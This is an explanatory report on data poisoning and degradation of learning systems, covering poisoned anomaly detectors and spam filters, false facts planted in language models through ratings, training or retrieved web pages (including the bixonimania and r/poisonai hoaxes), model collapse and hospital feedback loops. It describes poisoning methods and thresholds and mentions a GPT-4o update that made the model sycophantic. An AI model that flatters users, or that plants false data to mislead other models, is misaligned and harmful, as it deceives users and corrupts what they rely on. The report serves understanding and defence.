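The limit of 0.158 assumes that every honest record counts, however far the centre has moved. A working detector may learn only from records it accepts. Suppose the honest records are spread evenly between −3 and 3. A centre at 0 accepts all of them, but a centre at $c$ rejects those below $c-3$, which are the ones that would have pulled it back hardest. The share still accepted is $1-c/6$, and their average is $c/2$ instead of 0. The push and the pull now balance when

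$$0.05 \times 3 = 0.95\left(1-\frac{c}{6}\right)\frac{c}{2}$$

which gives $c = 0.33$, about twice the earlier figure. The malicious record at 3.2 now gets through.

With a larger share of planted records, the centre no longer settles. As it moves away, the pull from honest records grows until $c = 3$ and then weakens, because the detector accepts so few of them. In this example, a planted share above 20% always outweighs that pull. At 25%, the centre would have stopped at 1 unit if every honest record had counted. Because the detector rejects some of them, the centre passes 6 units after about 190 updates, and from then on the detector rejects every honest record and learns only from the attacker's.

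Kloft and Laskov recovered a limit by adding a safeguard. If the detector rejects more than a small share $\alpha$ of honest records, the operator restores an earlier version and stops the updates. The expected shift then stays below

$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

radii. With 5% bad data and $\alpha$ at 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053, so the safeguard restores nearly all of the original protection. It works only if the operator can measure false alarms reliably, which takes records known to be honest.

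They also checked the theory on recorded web traffic and 20 kinds of real attack. They calculated that an attacker would need to supply between about 5.5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack on a Microsoft web server, the calculated threshold was 15.2%. In simulation, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

Most models are more complicated than a single centre. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a broad family of models in which each update fits the newest data but is penalised for moving far from the previous parameters. If an attacker corrupts only a fixed number of rounds, however long training continues, a defence that compares successive updates can guarantee that the model's error shrinks towards the best achievable. If the attacker corrupts a constant share of the rounds and shifts the data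 in some direction, then for some problems no choice of penalty gives that guarantee. The centre that settles at 0.158 is a mild case because its error stops growing, although it never returns to zero while the attack continues.

A planted shift can look exactly like a real change in the world, so a penalty strong enough to block the planted shift also keeps the model from following real changes. Even a sudden large update is ambiguous, as Hu and Duan note. It may come from an attack, or from legitimate data correcting a model that earlier attacks pushed off course. Blocking a legitimate correction preserves the damage.

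### Spam filters, Tay and user ratings

Spam filters were among the first widely used programs to learn continually from material that strangers sent them. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed an organisation retrained the filter periodically, such as weekly, on all the mail its staff received. The attacker's messages were correctly labelled as spam but were full of ordinary words.

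SpamBayes gives each word a score based on $s$, the share of spam messages that contain it, and $h$, the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Leaving aside a smoothing step, the score is

$$\frac{s}{s+h}$$

In a spam filter trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a fairly rare word that appears in one spam message and 20 legitimate ones has a spam score of about 5%. After an attacker plants 101 spam messages containing the word, its score rises to 83%. If the planted messages also contain a common word, found in 10 of the original spam messages and 500 legitimate ones, that word's score rises only from 2% to 18%. The planted messages therefore do most of their damage through rarer words.

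When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the training text because the planted messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the original mail combined. Nelson and colleagues also tried to block particular messages, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 planted messages and a training set of 5,000, correctly guessing 30% of the target message's words changed its classification in 60% of cases.

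Microsoft's chatbot Tay, famous for being corrupted by its users, is a weaker example of data poisoning than its reputation suggests. According to Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *TayTweets with Trolls*, it imitated the conversational style of a 19-year-old woman and used people's replies to refine its conversation model. However, The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported that Tay would also repeat a message if a user told it to "repeat after me". Those posts required no learning, so not all of Tay's offensive output is evidence of poisoning. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, admitted that the company had overlooked this form of abuse.

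Chatbots can also learn from ratings. A 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The updated model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's early assessment was that this may have resulted from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. No attacker was involved, but people may have given higher ratings to answers that pleased them.

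An attacker can use the same channel on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel and colleagues showed that one user with no special access could plant false facts in a model through prompts and ratings alone. A few hundred examples had a measurable effect, and the effect persisted when they were mixed with honest feedback. The false facts later appeared in ordinary conversations with other users.

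### Language models updated on false claims

Metales and Grabenheinrich trained three small language models, with 1.5 billion to 3 billion parameters, on a stream of claims presented one after another. The stream mixed true facts about invented people with lies about those people and about real things. Some recent methods reduce training by using only claims with high surprise, meaning the model assigns them a low probability. A model trained this way then asserted 84% to 93% of all the lies in the stream, and 99% to 100% of the lies about facts it had previously learned.

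Most of the damage came from training on claims that nobody had checked, and choosing claims by surprise added to it. In a separate comparison, a learner that chose claims at random absorbed 89% of the lies about known facts, against 99.5% for the surprise-driven one. The damage was also narrow. With 30% lies in the stream, the surprise-driven model kept 93% of its other knowledge. The lies transferred weakly to new wordings, too. When Metales and Grabenheinrich rephrased the questions, their models gave the planted answer about known facts at most 37% of the time.

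Another experiment, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, tracked individual facts through thousands of training steps. The researchers used four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and 52 facts, each paired with a plausible falsehood. The false versions made Marseille the capital of France, for example, and replaced the hockey puck with a ball. The researchers wrote the claims in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum posts. They then trained the models further on text in which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the material gave the false version.

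When 10% of the text was false, the 3-billion-parameter model ended up giving the false answer in 8% of cases, the right one in 64% and neither in 28%. When 90% or more was false, over 55% of answers switched from right to false. The researchers' summary gives the same figure for a 50% share, but their detailed results for the 3-billion-parameter model show a much weaker effect at 50% than at 90%.

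We can use the update step to make a simple benchmark for these numbers. If a fact has only two possible answers and a share $\alpha$ of the text gives the false one, the false text raises that answer's probability $p$ with a strength of $\alpha(1-p)$, and the true text lowers it with a strength of $(1-\alpha)p$. These are equal when $p = \alpha$. A model that always gives its likelier answer should therefore stay right until most of the text is false, and then eventually get every fact wrong. The real models started getting a few facts wrong when 10% of the text was false, but still got some right at 100%. Some facts were probably weakly learned before the experiment began, and others so well learned that the training was too short to change the model's answers.

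The update text consisted only of these 52 items, so a 10% poisoned share means that a tenth of what the model read about those facts was false, not a tenth of the web. A full run had up to about 12 million tokens, or some 230,000 for each fact. A falsehood on a few web pages would get far less exposure, although a coordinated campaign on an obscure subject might come closer.

The researchers also tracked which answer was ahead after each of the layers through which a language model processes text. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the change was concentrated in roughly the last ten. When the poisoned model was asked for the fastest land animal, "cheetah" was ahead until about layer 28, when "tiger" overtook it. Copying the activity of selected layers from an unpoisoned version restored the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases, so at least some of the original knowledge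 had survived.

Early in the poisoning, the models could also produce fluent explanations for the false answers. When prompted to explain why helium's atomic number was 4, one generated the explanation that helium has four protons, when it has two. After more training, the wrong answers remained but the explanations broke down into repetition or chatter. Users are therefore more likely to be fooled in the earlier stage, when the explanations are still fluent. The test was somewhat leading, since the researchers supplied the false answer and asked the models to justify it.

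They also reported that poisoning badly damaged common-sense reasoning, but their own control casts doubt on this. On a test called HellaSwag, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.9% before the updates and averaged between 36.7% and 40.8% after poisoning, a drop of 12 to 16 points. Its score dropped by about 15 to 17 points when they updated it on text with no falsehoods. The drop was also no greater at 100% poison than at 10%. Training on a narrow, repetitive set of passages probably caused most of the drop. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more, but it had no clean control. Scores on TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, changed by little more than one point in either model.

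### Smooth averages and sudden flips

In the same experiment, a model would keep giving the right answer about a given fact through a long stretch of training, then switch to the false one between one measurement and the next. The researchers suggested that a false association stays hidden until the model has seen it often enough, and then takes over quickly.

A simpler mechanism could produce much the same pattern. Suppose the probability of "Marseille" rises steadily from 2% to 49% while that of "Paris" falls from 98% to 51%. A model that always gives its likelier answer replies "Paris" throughout, then switches to "Marseille" once that probability passes 50%. Chatbots often choose their words with some randomness, so a user might occasionally see the wrong answer before the switch. The change may also look more sudden than it was because the measurements were often more than a thousand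 training steps apart, although the researchers added extra ones around the first flips.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's and averaged the difference over all 52 facts. At a 100% poisoned share, this average fell from +0.5 near the start to −4.8 a tenth of the way through and −7.3 at the end. At 50%, it fell more slowly, to −0.6 halfway through and −1.5 at the end. Results varied widely between facts throughout, with a standard deviation of about 6 at the end of the 100% run, so the model strongly favored the false answer for some facts but still favored the true answer for others.

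The word "gradual" therefore describes the average score well, but not the change in any single fact. Each of the 52 facts accounts for 1.9 percentage points of the score, so if they flip at different times, the total falls in small steps that look like a smooth decline. The scores that Xing and colleagues reported for models trained on junk posts are also averages, and a smooth decline in them could hide similar jumps. Similarly, the detector's running centre rose by a few thousandths of a unit at a time, but the detector blocked the malicious record at 3.1 at the tenth update and accepted it at the eleventh.

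## When a model's own outputs become its training data

A model can degrade without any attacker when its own outputs end up in its training data. People publish text and pictures from generative models online, and developers later collect this material to train new models. False output can pass through respectable sources first, as when an invented disease entered a journal article. Predictive models, such as hospital risk scores, affect their training data indirectly. Doctors act on the models' advice, which changes what happens to patients, and the changed outcomes become training records.

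### How errors build up over generations

Suppose a model is trained only to generate realistic adult heights. The true heights have a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 cm. A developer measures $n = 100$ people, and the model learns their average. The variance of this average's error is $\sigma^2/n = 1$ cm², so by chance it typically misses the true mean by about 1 cm.

The model then generates 100 heights around its own average, and the developer trains a second model on those heights alone. The second model inherits the first one's error and adds a chance error of its own. Nothing pulls it back towards 170 cm, because only the first model learned from real people. The chance errors are independent, so their variances add up, and after $t$ generations

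$$\text{error variance} = t\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

After 10 generations the variance is 10 times what it was at the start, and the typical error is 3.2 cm.

Now suppose the developer keeps the 100 real heights and every later batch. At generation $t$ the newest batch is only $1/t$ of the data. It is centred on the previous estimate, which is also the average of all the older data, so the estimate moves only by the new batch's chance error divided by $t$. Variances scale with the square, which gives

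$$\text{error variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{t^2}\right)$$

The sum is 1.55 after 10 generations and never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. The typical error therefore always stays below 1.3 cm, even though the real heights' share of the data shrinks toward zero. Dey and Donoho proved in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) that the same limit holds for a large family of standard statistical models.

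### How variety disappears

The model also has to learn how much heights vary. The usual estimate is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean always fits its own sample a little too well, so the estimate comes out too small, by a factor of $(n-1)/n$ on average. If each generation's data replace the last, the shrinkage compounds:

$$\text{fitted variance} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^t$$

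With $n = 100$, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations, averaged over many repeats of the whole process. A few of these repeats, or chains, keep far more variance than the rest and raise the average. A typical chain keeps only about 13%. Statisticians often correct the estimate by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. The average then stays at 100%, but a typical chain still falls to about 36%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse on single chains, since nobody can afford to train a large language model many times and average the results. If the developer keeps the data from every generation, the average loss of variance in this example never exceeds 1.6%.

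Rare information disappears first. If one document in 500 mentions a certain rare disease, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 14% chance of not mentioning it. A model trained only on a sample that omits the disease cannot write about it, and neither can any model trained only on that model's output.

### The result that raised the alarm

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which prompted much of the public concern about model collapse, proved a version of the argument above. If each generation uses the corrected estimate and only the latest generation's data, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original data grows without limit.

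The researchers also tested a real language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. After training it further on Wikipedia articles, they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this output, which was as large as the original dataset, and repeated the process. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well, rose from 20 to 28. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

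When Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition, the models did even worse, with about twice the original perplexity, so repetitive text was not the cause of the degradation. The researchers' use of beam search probably contributed, though, because it looks for highly probable continuations and so discards unusual phrasing before chance has any effect.

The more important assumption is that each generation's text replaced the previous generation's. In another run, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into every generation's training data, and performance fell only slightly. They concluded that developers must preserve access to human-made data, especially because rare events in the data often concern marginalised groups.

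### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that old pages stay on the web as models add new ones. They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote as many new stories as the original collection held, and they then trained the next model from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones in the training data, the error on held-out stories rose with each generation, at every model size. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell.

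Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone might explain the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues checked this by replacing the data each time with purely synthetic data, in an amount that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly. In the height example, replacing the data this way would multiply the error variance by $1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots$, which is 2.9 after 10 generations and grows without limit.

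Results for other kinds of data were mostly similar. A model that generates molecular shapes held steady over eight generations when data accumulated. A face generator's error kept rising, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old, and its faces lost minor details such as glasses. Keeping the original data therefore prevents runaway error more reliably than it preserves rare features.

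OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the language experiment measured drift from that first dataset, not from human writing. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones.

### Mixtures of real and synthetic data

On the real web, people keep writing while models add their own text. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) derives the error of an estimated mean when a fixed share of each new batch is synthetic, meaning generated by the latest model. The table applies the paper's formula to batches of equal size, the first entirely real, and shows the error variance as a multiple of the first model's.

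| New data in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| All real, everything kept | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Half synthetic, everything kept | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 90% synthetic, everything kept | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| All synthetic, everything kept | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| All synthetic, earlier data discarded | 10 | 100 |

Fresh real data pull the estimate back toward the true value, much as honest records limited the retrained detector's drift. When the synthetic share is below one half, the error shrinks about as fast as it would with real data, apart from a constant factor. Above one half it shrinks more slowly, and at 100% it stops shrinking. In that case the developer would do better to use only the first batch, which would keep the multiple at 1.

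Classifiers can do worse. Amin and colleagues studied repeatedly picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, as the customs official did, while the previous classifier supplies some of the new labels. Once that classifier supplies more than half of them, wrong labels can outnumber right ones in the cases it gets wrong, and the error then stops falling, however much data arrives. Other algorithms avoid this, but Amin and colleagues did not consider how much computing those algorithms would need.

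Findings on small shares of synthetic data appear to conflict. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a small synthetic share did serious damage, others in which mixing in real data reduced or prevented the damage, and others in which synthetic data helped. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small, fixed shares of real data are not enough to prevent collapse and that earlier work underestimated the amount needed. But *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that the share of real data can shrink to nothing without collapse if all data accumulate, each generation has enough samples and the model meets certain standard statistical conditions. It also shows, using artificial examples, that without those conditions collapse can be arbitrarily fast even for a model that would learn correctly from real data.

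Part of the conflict comes from using different baselines. In the table, when the supply is half synthetic, the tenth model has a third of the first model's error variance, but more than three times the variance it would have had with the same amount of real data.

### Filtering synthetic data

Developers usually filter model output with human reviewers or another model before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this prevents collapse. The researchers trained an image generator on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degenerated badly without a filter, but with one they became sharp enough to look comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures.

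The improvement comes from the verifier, which already contains some information about what digits look like. The verifier's errors enter the model in the same way. Suppose a verifier for the height model uses an estimated mean of 172 cm. It will reject more short people than tall ones, so each retraining moves the model towards 172 cm. Yi and colleagues proved for a simple linear model that retraining ends up at the verifier's estimate. Making the verifier stricter changes only how fast the model gets there. A model that started 5 cm off would improve, while one that started 1 cm off would eventually get worse.

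Models also learn from one another's output. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represented this as a network with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. They found that a model's error stays under control if everything it learns from traces back, directly or through other models, to a stable source such as real data. A model can therefore train entirely on a good teacher model's output without collapsing, but it is at risk if it learns from a model that trains only on its own output.

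### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. In some papers, any increase in error is a collapse, while in others the error must grow without limit. Several definitions concern a loss of variety, such as the disappearance of rare cases, and one concerns outputs containing things that were never in the real data.

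Whether a model has collapsed can depend on the definition of collapse. In one experiment, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Wu and colleagues use a stricter test, which compares a model's error with that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. By that test, the height model that keeps all its synthetic data does collapse, because after 10 generations its error variance is more than 15 times that of a model trained on 10 batches of real heights.

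Schaeffer and colleagues think that the most pessimistic predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, above all that developers discard old data. Training sets have instead grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and filters have improved. They also calculated that, in a simple model where all the data is replaced each generation, the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset, so with web-scale data it would take trillions. They expect that average error will not blow up but that some rare data will disappear, though they do not know how much or how fast. Schaeffer and another team member also worked on the reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent.

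Their worry about rare data has some recent support. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained generators for six rounds on mixtures of real and synthetic pictures of clothing, adding random noise to some of the synthetic ones. Over a fifth of the generated pictures still counted as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. Noise can make other items count as bags while making the actual bags less typical, so the total number of bags can look normal even as typical bags become rarer.

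*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) still takes the pessimistic view that collapse is inevitable without real data, that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it, and that recovery is nearly impossible. The first claim is well supported when a model is trained only on its own latest output, but results on accumulated data and on filtering limit how far it applies. The second depends on how collapse is measured. The third is hard to accept when a developer still has the original data and can train again from scratch.

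None of these studies shows a collapse in a deployed model. The language experiments used models with at most 135 million parameters, which researchers deliberately retrained, and Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusions about commercial systems are a forecast. A mild collapse would also be hard to prove, because nobody outside the developer could compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained only on human text. Even developers may not know how much of their data is synthetic. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier studies of collapse offered no way to test an unlabelled collection of text for the problem.

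### When predictions change the records

A hospital risk model can spoil its own training data by helping doctors prevent deaths. Suppose that 1,000 patients a year arrive in intensive care with the same warning signs, and that 400 of them would die with ordinary care. A model trained on old records estimates their risk at 40%, above the hospital's 30% threshold, and flags them. Doctors give the flagged patients extra treatment, and only 240 die. If the hospital then retrains on that year's records, the model will estimate the risk at 24% and stop flagging these patients. They no longer get the extra treatment, and 400 die the next year.

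Every record in this example is accurate, but the records reflect how patients fared with the model's help, while doctors need to know how patients would fare without it. Adding more real data helps against collapse in generative models, but it does not help here if the new data have the same flaw.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this process in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. The researchers varied how often doctors followed the models and how well the resulting treatment worked, changed the patients' outcomes accordingly, and then trained or retrained models on the altered records.

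The researchers set each model to catch 90% of the patients who would have the bad outcome, and measured its specificity, the share of the other patients it correctly left unflagged. After one retraining, the model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity. For example, a model with 80% specificity would raise 190 false alarms among 950 survivors. After losses of that size, it would raise between about 260 and 490.

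One model can also degrade another. When Vaid and colleagues put a kidney injury model into use and then built a new model to predict death, the new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the records again understated patients' risk. With both models in use at once, each lowered the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

These losses are simulated, and their size depends on how closely doctors follow the advice and how well the treatment works, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The study also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive care data. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case, and suggested that hospitals may have to record when a model has influenced a patient's care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reported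 that an editorial published with the study compared the losses to the collapse of language models trained on their own output. The two are only partly alike, since the hospital models lose accuracy because treatment changes the outcomes, not because chance errors accumulate.

Retraining often helps when a model's advice cannot affect the outcome. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit, using six years of records. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen admitted patient above one who went home. Retraining every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months brought no further gain. Retraining probably helped by correcting for ordinary drift, with no feedback from the model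 to the patients' records.

This kind of feedback could occur outside simulations. Scotland's SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission, and family doctors can see it and may act on it. If they keep high-risk patients out of hospital, a new version trained on those patients' records could rate similar patients as low-risk. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which describes the score's fourth version, identifies this as a practical problem when replacing a version already in use.

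## False documents and faulty inputs reaching a model in use

A model can give worse answers while its parameters stay exactly the same, because its output also depends on what it receives at the moment of use. For a chatbot that searches the web before replying,

$$\text{answer} = f_\theta(q,\ d_1, \dots, d_k)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $q$ for the question and $d_1$ to $d_k$ for the passages that the system has found. Poisoned training data changes $\theta$, whereas a false web page changes only one of the $d$ terms.

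### How retrieval chooses what the model reads

When a user asks a question, a retrieval system turns it into a search, often by rewriting it as a few keywords. A search engine then ranks documents by how well they match. The system cuts the best matches into passages, keeps a handful and adds them to the question. The model writes an answer from the combined text. The search engine DuckDuckGo says its version, Search Assist, scans the web, writes a brief answer and links to one or two sources.

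Search engines rank pages mostly by relevance, and a page can closely match a question and still be false. They also favour sites with a good reputation, but a false post on a popular forum benefits from the reputation of the whole site.

A chatbot can answer wrongly because its search fails, even when nobody has planted false documents. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test in which six commercial chatbots each answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 were wrong. In 38.8% of the wrong answers, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in another 32.7% it had used a different source on the same broad topic. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The figure in the BBC's Hindi article was 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that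 put it at 10–12%, and answered 10%. When the chatbots found a correct source, they almost always answered correctly.

### Why rare subjects are exposed

Suppose a system gives the model five passages, and the search ranks true and false pages equally well, so that the five are in effect a random draw from the pages on the subject. With $N$ pages, of which $f$ are false, the chance that at least one false page reaches a set of $k$ passages is

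$$1 - \binom{N-f}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If two of the 200 pages on a subject are false, the chance that at least one gets into the retrieved set is about 5%, and both get in about once in 2,000 questions. If the subject has only three pages and two are false, the set has room for all three, so the model almost always receives two false passages and one true one.

False pages can also accumulate. The next table starts with 20 accurate pages on a subject and adds false ones.

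| False pages added to 20 accurate ones | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one of five passages is false | 0% | 41% | 71% | 89% | 98% | over 99% |
| Chance that most of the five are false | 0% | 0% | 4% | 19% | 50% | 80% |

If one false passage were enough to spoil an answer, quality would drop sharply with the first two pages. If the model always followed the majority, the first five pages would do little, and most of the damage would come between five and 20.

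An attacker can make a false claim more likely to reach a model by wording a page to match the questions people ask, or by repeating the claim on several sites. 404 Media's *AI Search* quotes researchers who found that just 13 words of retrieved text on a site like Reddit or Wikipedia could fairly consistently make AI agents output spam.

### How models weigh conflicting documents

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when documents disagree. The researchers collected 920 pairs of web pages on 81 health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. In each pair, one page agreed with the scientific evidence and the other contradicted it. The models had to answer yes or no when given no page, one page, and both pages in either order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the eight models.

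| Model | No page | Correct page | False page | Correct, then false | False, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3 8B (medical version of Llama) | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

A program that always answered "no" would have scored 73.5%, and without a retrieved page the models did only a little better. A correct page raised GPT-4o's score by 20 points, which is why developers use retrieval. A false page lowered GPT-4o's score by 13 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 38.

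The instructions told the models to answer from the pages they received. A model that always followed this instruction would have scored 0% when given a false page, so GPT-4o's score of 64.5% means that it went against the instruction in nearly two thirds of cases. The scores therefore measure both how closely a model follows instructions and how well it resists false information.

Given one correct page and one false page, GPT-4o answered correctly 94.5% of the time when the correct page came first and 81.1% when the false one did. The order hardly mattered for Meditron3, and it had opposite effects on the two Qwen-based models in the study. For some systems, then, a false page does more harm at the top of the search results than lower down.

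Further training on medical text made one model, Meditron3, much harder to mislead. When the models had the right answer on their own, a false page changed it to a wrong one 31.9% of the time for Meditron3, compared with 58.7% for Llama. Llama also remained almost certain of its answers whether the page was right or wrong, so its confidence would not have warned users of errors. The commercial models in this test are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may do better. But the tested models had all seen text about coffee and weight loss during training, and a model has no such knowledge to draw on when a subject is entirely invented.

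### Bixonimania, a disease that does not exist

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye disease to show how information gets into language models. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly caused sore, itchy eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who looked at screens too much. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team published two blog posts and then two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review.

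The papers were full of signs that they were fake. Osmanovic Thunström lists several in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name means roughly "the lying loser", worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. According to the methods section, the entire paper was made up. The authors thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and acknowledged funding from the Sideshow Bob Foundation. To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) explains that even the disease's name was wrong, because no doctor would call an eye condition a "mania".

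The abstract of the second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), is much more convincing. It describes 50 participants, half of whom spent twelve hours a day under blue light for four weeks. A specialist might notice that the wavelengths given, 500 to 700 nanometres, run from green to red rather than blue. The title mentions an "r-BS design", but the other jokes are outside the abstract, so a retrieval system that selected only the abstract would have left them out.

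In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and recommended seeing an eye doctor, and ChatGPT helped users judge whether their symptoms matched the condition. Another tool gave its prevalence as one in 90,000, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*.

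Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, and the only web pages about it were the false ones. People who described only their symptoms were better protected. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, which have a vast number of genuine pages. The chatbots suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the other possibilities and mentioned her screen time.

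She had designed the experiment around training data, and planted the text where Common Crawl would collect it. The dates suggest that at least the earliest answer came from live search instead. To Vima dates Copilot's reply to 13 April 2024, but the first paper appeared on 26 April, so Copilot could only have drawn on the blog posts, which were about four weeks old. Developers usually take months to gather text, train a model and release it, whereas Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine and could look up a new page immediately.

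Later answers could have drawn on the false papers through either training data or live search, because by 2026 the papers were old enough to be in the training data of new models and were still online. Someone could separate the two routes by asking the same questions with search switched off, or by looking for the word in the training data, which the companies do not publish. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* notes that answers vary with the wording and with what the system pulls from the internet, so repeating a question does little to show which route an answer took.

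The disease also got into the medical literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, cited one of the false papers. It appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, in November 2024, and Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the disease look more real to language models. The journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026 because the editors had lost confidence in the work over three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, *Retraction*). The authors disagreed with the decision.

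The chatbots' answers improved around the same time. In March 2026 the search tool Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT called it probably made up or fringe. In April, Straight Arrow News asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about dark circles and sore eyes, and none mentioned bixonimania. When the reporter asked about it by name, all three answered that it was not a real disease.

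OpenAI and Google credit newer models for the better answers. Publicity probably helped too, because *Nature* exposed the hoax in early April and other outlets followed, so a search for the word now finds many pages that call it fake. Publicity can't protect users from an invented disease that nobody has exposed yet.

### The president and the rabies bite

False posts can affect AI answers even about widely covered subjects. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The forum opened in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). One post claimed that Trump had died on 7 June after Vice President JD Vance bit him, and that Robert F. Kennedy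 Jr. had told Trump the bite would make him immortal.

A website called WKNA49 then published the story as news. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that Search Assist cited this article beside an unrelated ABC News report. A reader who glanced at the links would have seen a real broadcaster's name. WKNA49 was also hard to judge as a source. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* took it for an official news channel, while *When the Internet Lies to AI* calls it a fake local news site.

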